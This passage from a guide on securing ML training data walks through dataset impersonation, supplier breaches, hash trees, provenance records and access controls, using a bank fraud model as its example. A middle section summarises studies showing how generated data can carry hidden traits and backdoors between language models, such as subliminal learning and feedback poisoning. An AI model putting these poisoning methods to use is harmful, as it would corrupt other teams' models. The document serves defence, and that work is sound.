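On a hub such as Hugging Face, anyone with an account can publish a dataset, and the uploader, or anyone who steals the uploader's password, can usually replace the files later. An impostor can publish an altered copy under a similar name. The team should therefore follow a link from the publisher's own website or paper instead of searching the hub, then fix its download to one version and record that version's hash. It should repeat the checks for any later update.

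The publisher of a dataset may not be its original source. Many datasets are selections or mixtures of older ones and inherit their flaws. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from a larger LAION collection, so its users depend on the same expired domains. The team needs to trace the data back to whoever first collected it.

Download scripts need checking too. When Carlini and colleagues looked at two older face datasets that came with hashes, they found that only one of the six most popular scripts for each dataset verified the hashes. Users of the other scripts would have had no warning that the hashes were not protecting them.

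### Suppliers and labelling contractors

A commercial supplier gives the team someone to question and a contract to enforce, but the team also depends on the supplier's security, as a breach at Mercor in 2026 showed. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that attackers had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, an open-source library for connecting programs to AI services. The malicious code was available for only hours, but Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

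The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about that claim. Unconfirmed reports suggested the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action covered more than 40,000 people.

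A supplier's commercial success is weak evidence of its security. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation, despite the breach and the loss of Meta's business.

These reports describe only theft, but stolen credentials can also allow tampering. A customer in this position should therefore ask whether its recent deliveries are intact.

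LiteLLM suffered another attack in October 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that LiteLLM had accidentally published a master key in May. Its staff noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, which an attacker used months later. Users downloaded the compromised version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

Another question is whether the supplier has the rights to the data. According to the BHRRC, a group that monitors companies' human-rights records, one allegation in lawsuits against Mercor is that it trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. A customer can ask where the material came from before paying for it.

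These events suggest several questions and matching contract terms:

| Problem | Question for the supplier | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers came in through a software library | Which subcontractors and outside software can reach our data? | The supplier reports any breach affecting them within a fixed number of days |
| Customers could not be sure what the intruders had reached | What records show who has read or changed our data? | The supplier keeps those records and shares the relevant ones after a breach |
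| An exposed key stayed active for months | How quickly do you revoke a leaked credential? | The supplier revokes it at once and investigates its use |
| Contributors may not have owned the material | Who created this data, and what did they agree to? | The supplier guarantees its right to sell the data for training |

The contract should also require the supplier to identify and replace any affected delivery. The NSA recommends that customers strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, an honest supplier can sign it without having checked the data thoroughly. The certificate is more useful if the supplier must also describe the checks it carried out.

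Using a labelling contractor usually means sending data out as well as getting it back. If the bank hired one to mark suspicious payments, it would have to share customers' transactions, which a breach like Mercor's could expose. The bank should first remove names and card numbers and send only the fields that a labeller needs. To check the work, it can mix in payments that its own investigators have already resolved and give some records to two labellers independently. This catches careless labelling fairly well, but a dishonest labeller who falsifies the labels on only one merchant's payments will probably pass unless the test records happen to include that merchant.

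### Data generated by another model

Text from another model is cheap and often good enough to train on, but whoever trained or instructed that model may have influenced the text in ways no reader can see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

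In the original experiments, this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For instance, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The theory is that two copies of a base model start with the same parameters, so the adjustments that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers also move it towards the teacher's other traits.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. With the same instructions in training and testing, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. With no instructions in testing,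 it mentioned them in 12.9%.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model. They also found far weaker transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any comparison student did, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, 14% of students did so, and their median increase was 2.5 points. These models had at most about a billion parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Using a teacher from a different family therefore seems to greatly reduce the risk from number lists, but not eliminate it.

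Traits more serious than a preference for wolves can pass on in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of requests with a woman's name and for none with a man's. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at chess produced students that tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

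In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a purchased text file wouldn't contain. Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a version of the French backdoor using only the lists of numbers, but they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000.

Ordinary written answers appear to be a bigger problem for buyers than lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer everyday questions briefly while favouring a particular person, country or religion. They then deleted every answer with a detectable sign of the preference, so the remaining dataset looked normal. Student models from other model families still picked up the preference. When asked for their favourites, Qwen3-14B gave the planted answer 96% of the time for one target and Llama-3.1-8B gave it 74% of the time, but Gemma-4-12B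 gave it only 6% of the time. Models trained on clean data never gave it.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that filtered or rewrote the data, and none consistently stopped the attack. These included a filter model given an exact description of the attack and a separate model that paraphrased every answer. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) found that filtering worked better on number lists, but only when it was broad. Correcting one visible statistical feature made no detectable difference, while banning a wider set of features cut the transfer to 26% of its original strength.

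A team buying generated data should therefore ask which model wrote it, whether anyone had fine-tuned that model, and what instructions the model was given, rather than rely on reading or filtering the data. If the supplier can't answer, the team may do better to generate the data itself, using a documented model and its own instructions. Mixing in data from other sources might also help, because the strength of the effect in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, unlike the backdoors that needed a roughly fixed number of examples.

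All of these experiments used language models, so they provide little evidence about the bank's fraud classifier. The bank should still ask its merchant-data supplier which columns a model filled in. If a language model assigns each merchant's trade by reading the merchant's website, a dishonest merchant could influence the entry by rewriting the site.

### An intake procedure for the bank

A sample like the one on the data scientist's laptop can do as much harm as the full file, so the procedure should begin before the first download:

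1. Record the purpose. The data scientist writes down which model needs the data, which columns it will use and what would happen if they were wrong. The bank should leave out columns it has no use for, because each one gives an attacker another opening.

2. Identify the publisher. The bank confirms the supplier's identity and asks who compiled the entries. If the complaint histories come from public review sites, anyone who can post a review can alter them. The bank then has the problems of a web crawl, even though it is paying a supplier.

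3. Check the rights. The licence has to allow the bank to train a model, which permission to look up merchants may not cover. Some merchants are individuals trading under their own names, so the bank's privacy staff may need to approve the data as well.

4. Download into the quarantine area. The machine there should hold no customer records and no credentials for other systems, in case a file contains hostile code. The security engineer keeps an untouched copy of the original.

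5. Compare the file with the publisher's hashes. The bank should get these by a separate route, since an intruder who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it. If the supplier has none, the bank can ask it to compute one and confirm it by phone. The bank also records its own hash and, as the NSA recommends, signs the dataset at intake.

6. Sample the contents. Somebody who knows the payments business compares a random selection of entries with an independent source, such as a company register. They should also look up the merchants that matter most to the model, including those with many confirmed frauds in the bank's own records but no complaints in the supplier's file.

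7. Accept, restrict or reject. Someone other than the data scientist makes the decision and writes down the reasons. Restricting might mean dropping the complaint column, or using the data for analysis but not for training.

Random sampling is good at finding widespread faults and poor at finding a targeted attack. With the 300 altered entries in two million from the earlier example, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains at least one of them is:

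1 − (1 − 0.00015)^500 ≈ 7%

The bank would need to sample about 20,000 entries for a 95% chance of including a false one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. The reviewer should therefore also choose some merchants deliberately.

Each new delivery needs the same checks, although most of the answers will carry over. The bank can also automatically compare it with the previous one and list every merchant whose trade or complaint history has changed. A fraudulent merchant whose complaints have all disappeared will be much easier to spot in that list than among two million entries. This comparison isn't possible for the first delivery.

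A team of two or three people can do most of this. Writing down the purpose, identifying the publisher, reading the licence and comparing hashes should take a few hours for a straightforward dataset. A temporary cloud machine with no access to other systems can serve as the quarantine area. Checking a few hundred entries might take another day or two, and a short script can compare deliveries.

A small team probably can't audit a supplier's security, verify thousands of entries by hand or vet a web crawl. It may also lack the bargaining power to change a supplier's standard contract. It can still send the supplier the questions and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to restrict or reject the data. It can also favour datasets that come as complete files with hashes from an identifiable publisher, which avoids many of the labour-intensive checks.

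## How can a team tell where a dataset came from and whether it has changed?

Suppose the bank trains on the merchant file six months after accepting it. By then, the data engineer has joined it to the transactions, someone has dropped the broken rows, and several people have had permission to edit the results. Before relying on the data, the team needs to answer four questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

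| Question | Main tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the data? | Digital signature | Whether the signer was honest, and whether anyone else had the key |
| Has it changed? | Hash, compared with one from a trusted earlier date | Whether the data was sound on that date |
| How was it made? | Provenance record | Whether the record is complete and accurate |
| Is it true? | Comparison with independent evidence | Anything the reviewer did not compare |

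A valid signature identifies who signed a dataset but doesn't prove that the data is free of poisoning. If an employee of the supplier alters 300 entries before the company signs the file, the signature will be valid, every hash will match and the provenance record will name the right company. The NSA guidance gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are cryptographically secured details of a media file's origin and edits. They help people judge whether a file is authentic, but they can't show on their own that its content is true.

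### Hashes and signed manifests

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character value, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value.

Most datasets consist of many files, so publishers list the hashes in a manifest and sign that:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into the manifest, along with the dataset's version and date.
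3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds.
4. The recipient checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which should come by a separate route.
5. The recipient recomputes every hash, compares it with the manifest and looks for missing or extra files.

An intruder could still send an old version of the dataset with a valid signature, so the recipient should also check the version and date. OpenSSF points out that signing helps only when somebody verifies the signatures. The safest approach is for the training software to run these checks every time and stop if one fails.

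### A hash tree with four records

A single hash for a large file shows that something changed but not where. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can locate the change. For example, a dataset might contain four payments, of which only payment 3 has the label "fraud". H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end.

The software first hashes each payment together with its label, which gives four leaves: A, B, C and D. For payment 3, C = H(payment 3 ‖ fraud). It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and finally hashes the two results to get the root. Now an intruder changes the label of payment 3 to "legitimate":

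| Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | A, B, C, D | A, B, C′, D |
| Left pair | E = H(A ‖ B) | E |
| Right pair | F = H(C ‖ D) | F′ = H(C′ ‖ D) |
| Root | R = H(E ‖ F) | R′ = H(E ‖ F′) |

The new label changes C, which changes F, which changes the root. If the bank has kept the old tree, it can trace the change back down from the root. The roots differ, so it compares E and F with their old values. E still matches, so payments 1 and 2 haven't changed. F doesn't match, and below it only C differs.

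The tree also lets a reviewer check one record without having the others. To check payment 3, the reviewer needs the payment, the hashes D and E, and the trusted root. The number of extra hashes grows slowly, from two for four records to 21 for the two million entries in the merchant file.

The software has to format every record the same way before hashing it, or a date written in a different style would change the root. It also has to separate the fields, or payment 1 for £23 and payment 12 for £3 would both become "123" and have the same hash.

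Leaves can also leak information, because someone who obtains one can guess the record's contents, hash each guess and look for a match. The bank should keep the leaves private, or add a random secret value to each record before hashing it.

### Forty-eight changed labels

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) measured the damage a few false labels could do and proposed a hash tree as a defence. The experiment used about 9,600 sound recordings of vehicles at junctions in Melbourne. Dahme trained a model to recognise six kinds of vehicle, then changed 48 training labels from "truck" to "car" and trained it again. Across three runs, the poisoned model classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as before.

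The 48 labels were 0.5% of the dataset but about a quarter of the truck examples used for training, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on common classes. The accuracy figures are also puzzling. Trucks made up about 2.7% of the recordings, so if the original model had recognised nearly all of them, misclassifying 95.7% should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points. Perhaps the original model already mistook many trucks for other vehicles, or the poisoned model did better on the remaining classes. Even a fall of 2.6 points would be easy to overlook.

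In Dahme's design, each leaf is a hash of the recording's identifier, its label, and the hashes of the sound file and the processed version used for training. Someone signs the root, and the training program recomputes it before loading any data and stops if even one label has changed. Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log so that nobody can quietly substitute a new one.

The tree detects only changes made after someone builds it. One of the possible attackers Dahme lists is a compromised labelling company, which could falsify labels before then, and the tree would record those false labels as the originals. Dahme calls cryptographic measures the only reliable defences. That seems too strong, since the same paper lists checking the results for each class separately as a way to catch changed labels. The bank should build its first tree as early as it can, ideally when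 investigators close a case.

Some labels will change for good reasons, because customers may report fraud months later. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. A second person should approve the revision, and needs to see what changed to do so. *Source integrity threats*, part of the SLSA framework for securing the way people build software, describes a reviewer who sees only that a file's hash is different and so can't tell a harmless edit from a malicious one. The bank's reviewer should get a list of the altered labels, with the old and new values side by side.

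### What a provenance record should hold

A usable record for the merchant data would have these entries:

| Field | What the bank writes down | What it could not establish otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The supplier, the download address and whoever compiled each column | Who could have altered the data before delivery |
| Date | When the supplier made the file and when the bank downloaded it | Whether the file predates a known breach |
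| Version | The delivery number and the delivery it replaces | Which of several similar files a model was trained on |
| Licence | The full text, with any limits on training | Whether the bank may use the data for this model |
| Collector | The person or automated job that obtained the file | Whom to ask about the download |
| Transformations | Each script, its version and settings, and the row counts before and after | Why a record changed or disappeared |
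| Access history | Who read or edited the data, and when | Who could have made an unexplained change |
| Hash | The value at intake and after every transformation | At which step the data changed |

The team should record a dataset's origin when it receives the data, because some of the details may be impossible to recover later. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, note that a supplier can change how it cleans data, or a crawling service how it removes duplicates, without telling anyone. Unless the recipient recorded the state of the source at each delivery, nobody can later work out why two deliveries differ.

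An intruder who can edit the record of a dataset's history can hide a change to the data. The NSA therefore recommends a signed ledger in which entries can be added but never altered. When someone crops an image, for example, the cropped version becomes a new entry with a note of the change. The NSA accepts that a team may sometimes need to delete old material. A bank could delete a customer's data but keep an entry recording who removed it and when.

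### Connecting raw data to models

Some authors distinguish between "provenance" and "lineage". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for its later transformations. A team needs to record both and link the records.

Versioning gives each state of a dataset a permanent identifier. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save snapshots, so a training job's record can identify the exact version used while engineers keep changing the data. Lineage links those versions. The record for the bank's joined table would list the payments extract, the merchant delivery and the version of the script that joined them. The cleaned table's record would point to the joined table, and the model's record would point to the cleaned table and the training settings. Anyone could then trace a model back to its data suppliers or find every model trained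 on a particular delivery.

OpenSSF advises teams never to replace the original data during processing. It also recommends giving each source a trust level and making sure cleaning jobs don't accidentally mix data from different levels. When the bank deliberately joins two sources, it makes sense to give the result the lower of their two levels.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could produce a full list of those models because no software tracked the lineage from the dataset to the models derived from it.

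A team can reconstruct some of a dataset's lineage afterwards. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to search papers, project pages and blog posts for the origins of 83 popular post-training datasets, and sent uncertain findings to human experts. They found a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The method can find a source only if somebody mentioned it, so it has probably missed some links.

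The network revealed problems that the datasets' own descriptions did not. The dataset Caco-1.3M contained 37.95% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. Its makers had inherited the questions from earlier datasets rather than adding them directly. Poisoned records could spread in the same way. Li and colleagues also measured a duplication rate of 46.48% in a dataset called open-instruct-v1, which had taken in the same source by more than one route. If that source had been poisoned, the duplicates would have multiplied the number of poisoned examples, which often determines whether a backdoor works.

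### Standards, and how complete the records are

Several kinds of document can carry this information from one organisation to another:

| Format | What it holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset card or datasheet | A description of the contents, collection, intended uses and licence | Mostly prose, which software can't easily check |
| AI bill of materials | A machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system | Often has empty or uninformative fields |
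| Provenance metadata standard | Common fields for a dataset's origin and history | Useful only once many organisations adopt it |
| Signed attestation | A producer's claim about a file or process, with a signature | Proves who made the claim, not that it is true |

A bill of materials is the most natural way to track many datasets at once. The G7 cybersecurity working group published minimum contents for one in May 2026 (G7, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*, the dataset section covers provenance, content, statistical properties, sensitivity, licensing and the tools used to create or modify the data. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the list also includes hashes, dependencies and model lineage, and supplements the general list for software rather than replacing it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects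 the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

A separate provenance standard is at an earlier stage. The standards body OASIS Open published a first draft for comment in May 2026 (OASIS Open, *Data Provenance (DPS) TC*, 2026). The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, recommends attestations, in which whoever produces a model or dataset signs specific claims about it. OpenSSF (2025) has described extending its model-signing project to datasets, with all the hashes in one manifest.

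Few public records come close to meeting these standards. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39.35% of the bills named any dataset. Nearly all had a filled-in description field, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) were more than placeholder text.

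Some of these gaps may come from the software that generated the bills. It left the "intended use" field empty for every model, although many publishers describe intended uses. The researchers acknowledge that its extraction method may have affected the results. The score also measures only whether a field is filled in, so a false dataset name would count as much as a true one.

An audit that used a different method also found large gaps. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, started with Hugging Face models that had at least one "like" and the models those were built on, about 152,000 in total. They could link only about 26% of those models to an identifiable training dataset, even after counting datasets declared by an earlier model in the chain. They could not find a dataset for nearly a fifth of the dataset names that publishers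 gave.

Datasets often name a licence without including its text. In the study by Erfan and colleagues, 73.14% of the bills named a licence. Jewitt and colleagues checked 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive licences, which require anyone who passes the data on to include the licence text, and found that 96.5% lacked it. A data scientist should therefore save the licence text when downloading a dataset, and ask the publisher about it if it is missing.

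These figures describe public repositories, mostly for models. Companies may keep better internal records, but a team that downloads public data will usually have to write much of the provenance record itself.

### The same files in a different mixture

In an OpenSSF scenario, an insider changes the proportions of two approved sources from 50/50 to 70/30. Hash checks on the data can't detect this attack because the files stay the same.

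The change may still be enough to make a poisoning attack work. Suppose a team draws one million examples from two sources, and one in every 10,000 examples in the less carefully curated source is poisoned. An even split brings in about 50 poisoned examples, while a 70/30 split in favor of that source brings in about 70. In the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning experiments described earlier, attacks needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, so the extra 20 could allow an attack to succeed.

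The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) says that teams must record these proportions cryptographically. In practice, the signed manifest should include hashes of the data files, the configuration file and the code, because a script can override the configured proportions. The training job should not start if any hash differs.

Less obvious settings can have a similar effect. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a retry policy, which controls how often a pipeline tries again after a failed download. If the better source is slow and someone reduces the number of retries, less of its data will arrive. The team should therefore count the examples that the training job loads from each source and compare the totals with the approved proportions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends keeping such usage statistics in the manifest.

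Signing won't stop an insider who is authorised to sign, so someone else has to review the change. The request should explain why the proportions need to change, how many examples each source will now supply and how far the team trusts that source.

### When a valid record describes a poisoned model

A poisoned model can have a complete set of valid signatures. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training system, which then signs the attacker's model as usual. Something similar happened to LiteLLM in early 2026, when attackers used its own build system to publish a malicious release.

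An independent party can often detect tampering in ordinary software by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. This doesn't work for most trained models. Processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences accumulate over millions of adjustments. Two training runs can therefore produce different parameters even if nobody tampered with either, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

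Stricter rules for producing provenance records can make them harder to falsify. According to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, at SLSA's higher levels a trusted part of the build system writes nearly all of the record, so the person running the job can't simply fill in false details. The team still has to trust that part of the system.

Data preparation is easier to verify because most of its steps can give identical results every time. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking these steps by hash, which leaves only training to weaker forms of assurance. At the bank, a colleague could repeat the joining and cleaning from the original files on a separate machine, then compare the root of the resulting table with the root of the one used for training. A match would be good evidence that nobody had altered the table, provided the colleague had also reviewed the scripts. A mismatch would need investigating,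 but it could have an innocent cause, such as a different library version or a random step without a fixed seed.

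## How should an organisation's own data be obtained and protected?

The bank's original payment records may be unsound even if nobody altered the training table during preparation. Customers, some of them fraudsters, create those records each time they pay, and investigators and engineers can edit them. Unlike a buyer of outside data, the bank runs the systems that record the payments, so it can limit who writes to them, wait for more reliable labels and trace a suspicious record to an account.

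### Payments that train the next model

A fraudster can put a false label into the bank's training data without breaking into its systems. If the model misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it before the next training run, the payment enters the training data as legitimate. The new model is then slightly more likely to accept similar payments, and the fraudster can try a larger amount.

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) simulated poisoning attacks on six fraud detection models, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. Their attacker controlled 30 customers' accounts for up to two months and imitated each customer's usual spending. With little or no knowledge of the model, the attacker stole between about €42,000 and €388,000 on average, depending on the model and the attacker's strategy. These totals include money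 the attacker could have stolen by evading detection alone, so they don't isolate the effect of poisoning. Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference.

The researchers then added correctly labelled artificial frauds to the training data. This stopped some attacks completely and reduced the losses from most others, although it sometimes increased losses for one of the six models. False alarms also rose by 13% to 83%. A bank that investigates 1,000 false alarms a day would have another 130 to 830 to investigate.

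An easier defence is to wait before using new payments for training. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long a working system took to block compromised cards. It blocked only 1% within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most cards took up to a week or ten days to block, and some customers reported frauds weeks later. If the bank retrained every night on the previous day's payments, roughly 70% of newly compromised cards would still look legitimate.

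The bank can measure how long its fraud reports take to arrive and keep payments out of the training data until, say, 95% of reports have usually arrived. The model will then learn about new kinds of fraud later, so investigators will need hand-written rules to catch them in the meantime.

Some labels never arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that bias appears when the model's own decisions affect which cases get a label. Investigators at the bank mostly check payments that the model has flagged, so a fraud that the model misses may remain permanently recorded as legitimate if the customer doesn't notice it. To find such cases, investigators should also check a small random sample of the payments that the model passed.

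If a fraudster makes harmless-looking payments from their own accounts, waiting for complaints won't help because there is no victim, but the bank can limit how much of its training data comes from any one source. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends this after describing at least four large attempts, between late 2017 and early 2018, to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting spam as legitimate. It also recommends comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and testing it on a fixed set of known cases before release. It gives no figures for how well these measures worked.

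Limiting how many payments from each account are used for training makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Suppose a fraudster makes 40 payments a day from each of five accounts for 60 days, or 12,000 in total. If the bank uses at most 100 payments per account, only 500 get in, though that could still be enough to plant a backdoor. If the five accounts share a device or address, applying the limit to them jointly would reduce the number to 100, and the fraudster would have to create more convincing identities to get more in.

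### Feedback from users

The bank's app might ask customers to confirm that they made an unusual payment, but a thief who controls a customer's phone can answer yes. The bank should therefore weigh the answer against other evidence, such as a recent change of device, rather than turn it directly into a label.

Organisations that train chatbots on users' ratings have a similar problem. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested an attack that requires only prompts and ratings. The user prompted the model in a way that sometimes produced a false answer, then rated that answer highly. The researchers mixed 200 malicious examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before this training and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on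 the version of the attack.

The false claims had much less effect on open-ended answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the model repeated planted claims in only 16% of these answers. Insecure programming was easier to teach. With 200 malicious examples, the flaw appeared in 60% of the model's answers to open-ended coding tasks. The researchers suggest that feedback strengthens what a model can already do more easily than it overrides what the model knows. The NSA guidance recommends retesting a model whenever it incorporates user feedback, and protecting that feedback as carefully as other training data.

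### Employees who can change the data

An employee can do more damage than most customers because the employee may be able to edit labels directly. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, reports an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in insurance data reduced a fraud model's recall, the share of real frauds it catches, from 88% to 47%. Out of 1,000 frauds, the model would catch 470 instead of 880. Someone with write access to the right table could change 5% of a bank's labels with a short script, which an outsider would struggle to do.

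The measures described earlier, such as signing versions and having a second person approve label changes, make a bulk edit hard to hide. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends monitoring for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours.

These measures are weaker against an investigator who takes bribes to close real fraud cases as legitimate. Deciding cases is the investigator's job, so the false labels arrive through the normal process. The bank can have a second investigator re-examine a random 5% of closed cases. If the dishonest investigator has falsified 50 cases, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

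1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The second investigator still has to recognise the false decision, and shouldn't know what the first one decided.

### How a copy becomes a second target

A copy made for analysis, like the one in the bank's shared folder, is a second target to protect, and people can forget it exists.

Microsoft's AI researchers made this kind of mistake in July 2020, when they published image-recognition models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a link to the storage account that held the files. The link opened the entire account, including 38 terabytes of private data, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* by Wiz, a cloud security company. Wiz found backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. The link worked for nearly three years, until Microsoft disabled it in June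 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

Microsoft (2023) stated that the backups belonged to two former employees and that the link had exposed no customer data. Neither company reported that anyone had misused the link. But the link also let visitors delete and overwrite files, so an attacker could have replaced the models others were downloading.

The account's settings showed it as private because the link granted the access. Microsoft's scanner had detected the link, but the company's process wrongly marked it as a false positive.

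Microsoft advises creating links that open only the necessary files, allow only the necessary operations and expire within an hour. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares externally. The separate account is the stronger safeguard, because a badly configured link can then expose only files the organisation meant to share.

### An internal request at the bank

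Suppose the data scientist wants to know whether a merchant's complaint history helps to predict fraud. They could find out using much less than a full year of payments (perhaps 12 million from 200,000 cards), although copying the whole year would be easiest.

The data scientist first writes down why the data is needed, in enough detail that someone could find grounds to refuse the request. "Test whether complaint history improves fraud detection" is specific enough, but "fraud analytics" is too broad because it would justify almost any request.

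The purpose determines which rows to request. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a payment looks suspicious mainly when it differs from the cardholder's habits, so the data scientist needs complete histories for the chosen cards. If 6,000 cards had a confirmed fraud, the request could cover those and 14,000 others chosen at random, for a total of 20,000, or a tenth of the bank's cards. Compromised cards would make up 30% of this sample but only 3% of all the bank's cards, and the data scientist must correct for that difference when estimating the model's accuracy.

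The data scientist then asks for as few fields as possible, in the least revealing form that still works:

| In the payments system | In the extract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Nothing | The model does not need them |
| Card number | A random token, the same for every payment on that card | Links a card's payments together |
| Home postcode | Approximate distance from home to the merchant | Shows unusual travel without giving the address |
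| Birth date | Ten-year age band | The exact date adds little |
| Merchant, amount and time | The original values | The test depends on them |
| Fraud label | The label and the date of confirmation | Shows what the bank knew at each point |

The request goes to the data's owner, the manager responsible for the payment records. The owner checks that each field serves the stated purpose. A data engineer then prepares the extract, so the data scientist never needs access to the payments system.

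Access ends automatically after 30 days unless the owner approves an extension. The approval matters as much as the expiry date, because an expiry date can be extended. Microsoft's link expired in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051 the next day.

The data scientist works on the extract in a separate environment that blocks downloads to laptops. The bank logs each query, including who ran it and how many rows it returned, and sends an alert if somebody reads an unusually large number of rows. Charts and models made from the extract may reveal some of its contents, so they keep the extract's confidentiality level. The NSA recommends the same rule for the output of AI systems in general.

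When the work ends, the data scientist and data engineer delete the copies, including those in temporary files, backups and saved notebook results. If the extract has its own encryption key, destroying the key makes any copies still encrypted with it unreadable, but not files that someone has already decrypted and exported. The owner should keep the exact version of the data used to train any model that goes into service, because investigators would need it if the model later went wrong.

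A small company can do all this with a shared form and a database account that expires.

### Separated areas, least privilege and encryption

The OWASP AI Exchange suggests dividing the development environment so that each area can have its own access rules. Its examples include areas for external data, data engineering, training, and data collected by the live system.

At the bank, the merchant file would move from the quarantine area to a preparation area, where the team would join it to the payments extract. Data scientists could read the originals there but write only to working copies. The training area would accept only approved versions, and nobody could edit data inside it. An attacker who took over a data scientist's account could alter a working copy, but would need someone else's approval to get that data into the final model.

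This arrangement depends on least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access that their current task requires. Permission to read data should be separate from permission to change it, since most exploratory analysis requires only reading. Similarly, the nightly job that copies transactions does not need permission to delete them.

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. The bank should encrypt data in storage, in case someone steals a disk or a backup, and in transit, in case someone intercepts it. The NSA recommends AES-256, a widely used standard, for both. But encryption doesn't stop a person or program with valid access from reading the data, because the storage system decrypts the files for them. Encryption would not have prevented the exposure at Microsoft, where the link gave valid access.

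Some processors can also protect data during computation, an approach called confidential computing. With suitable software, this can hide the training data even from the engineers who run the training job. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends it where it is available.

### Why removing names is not enough

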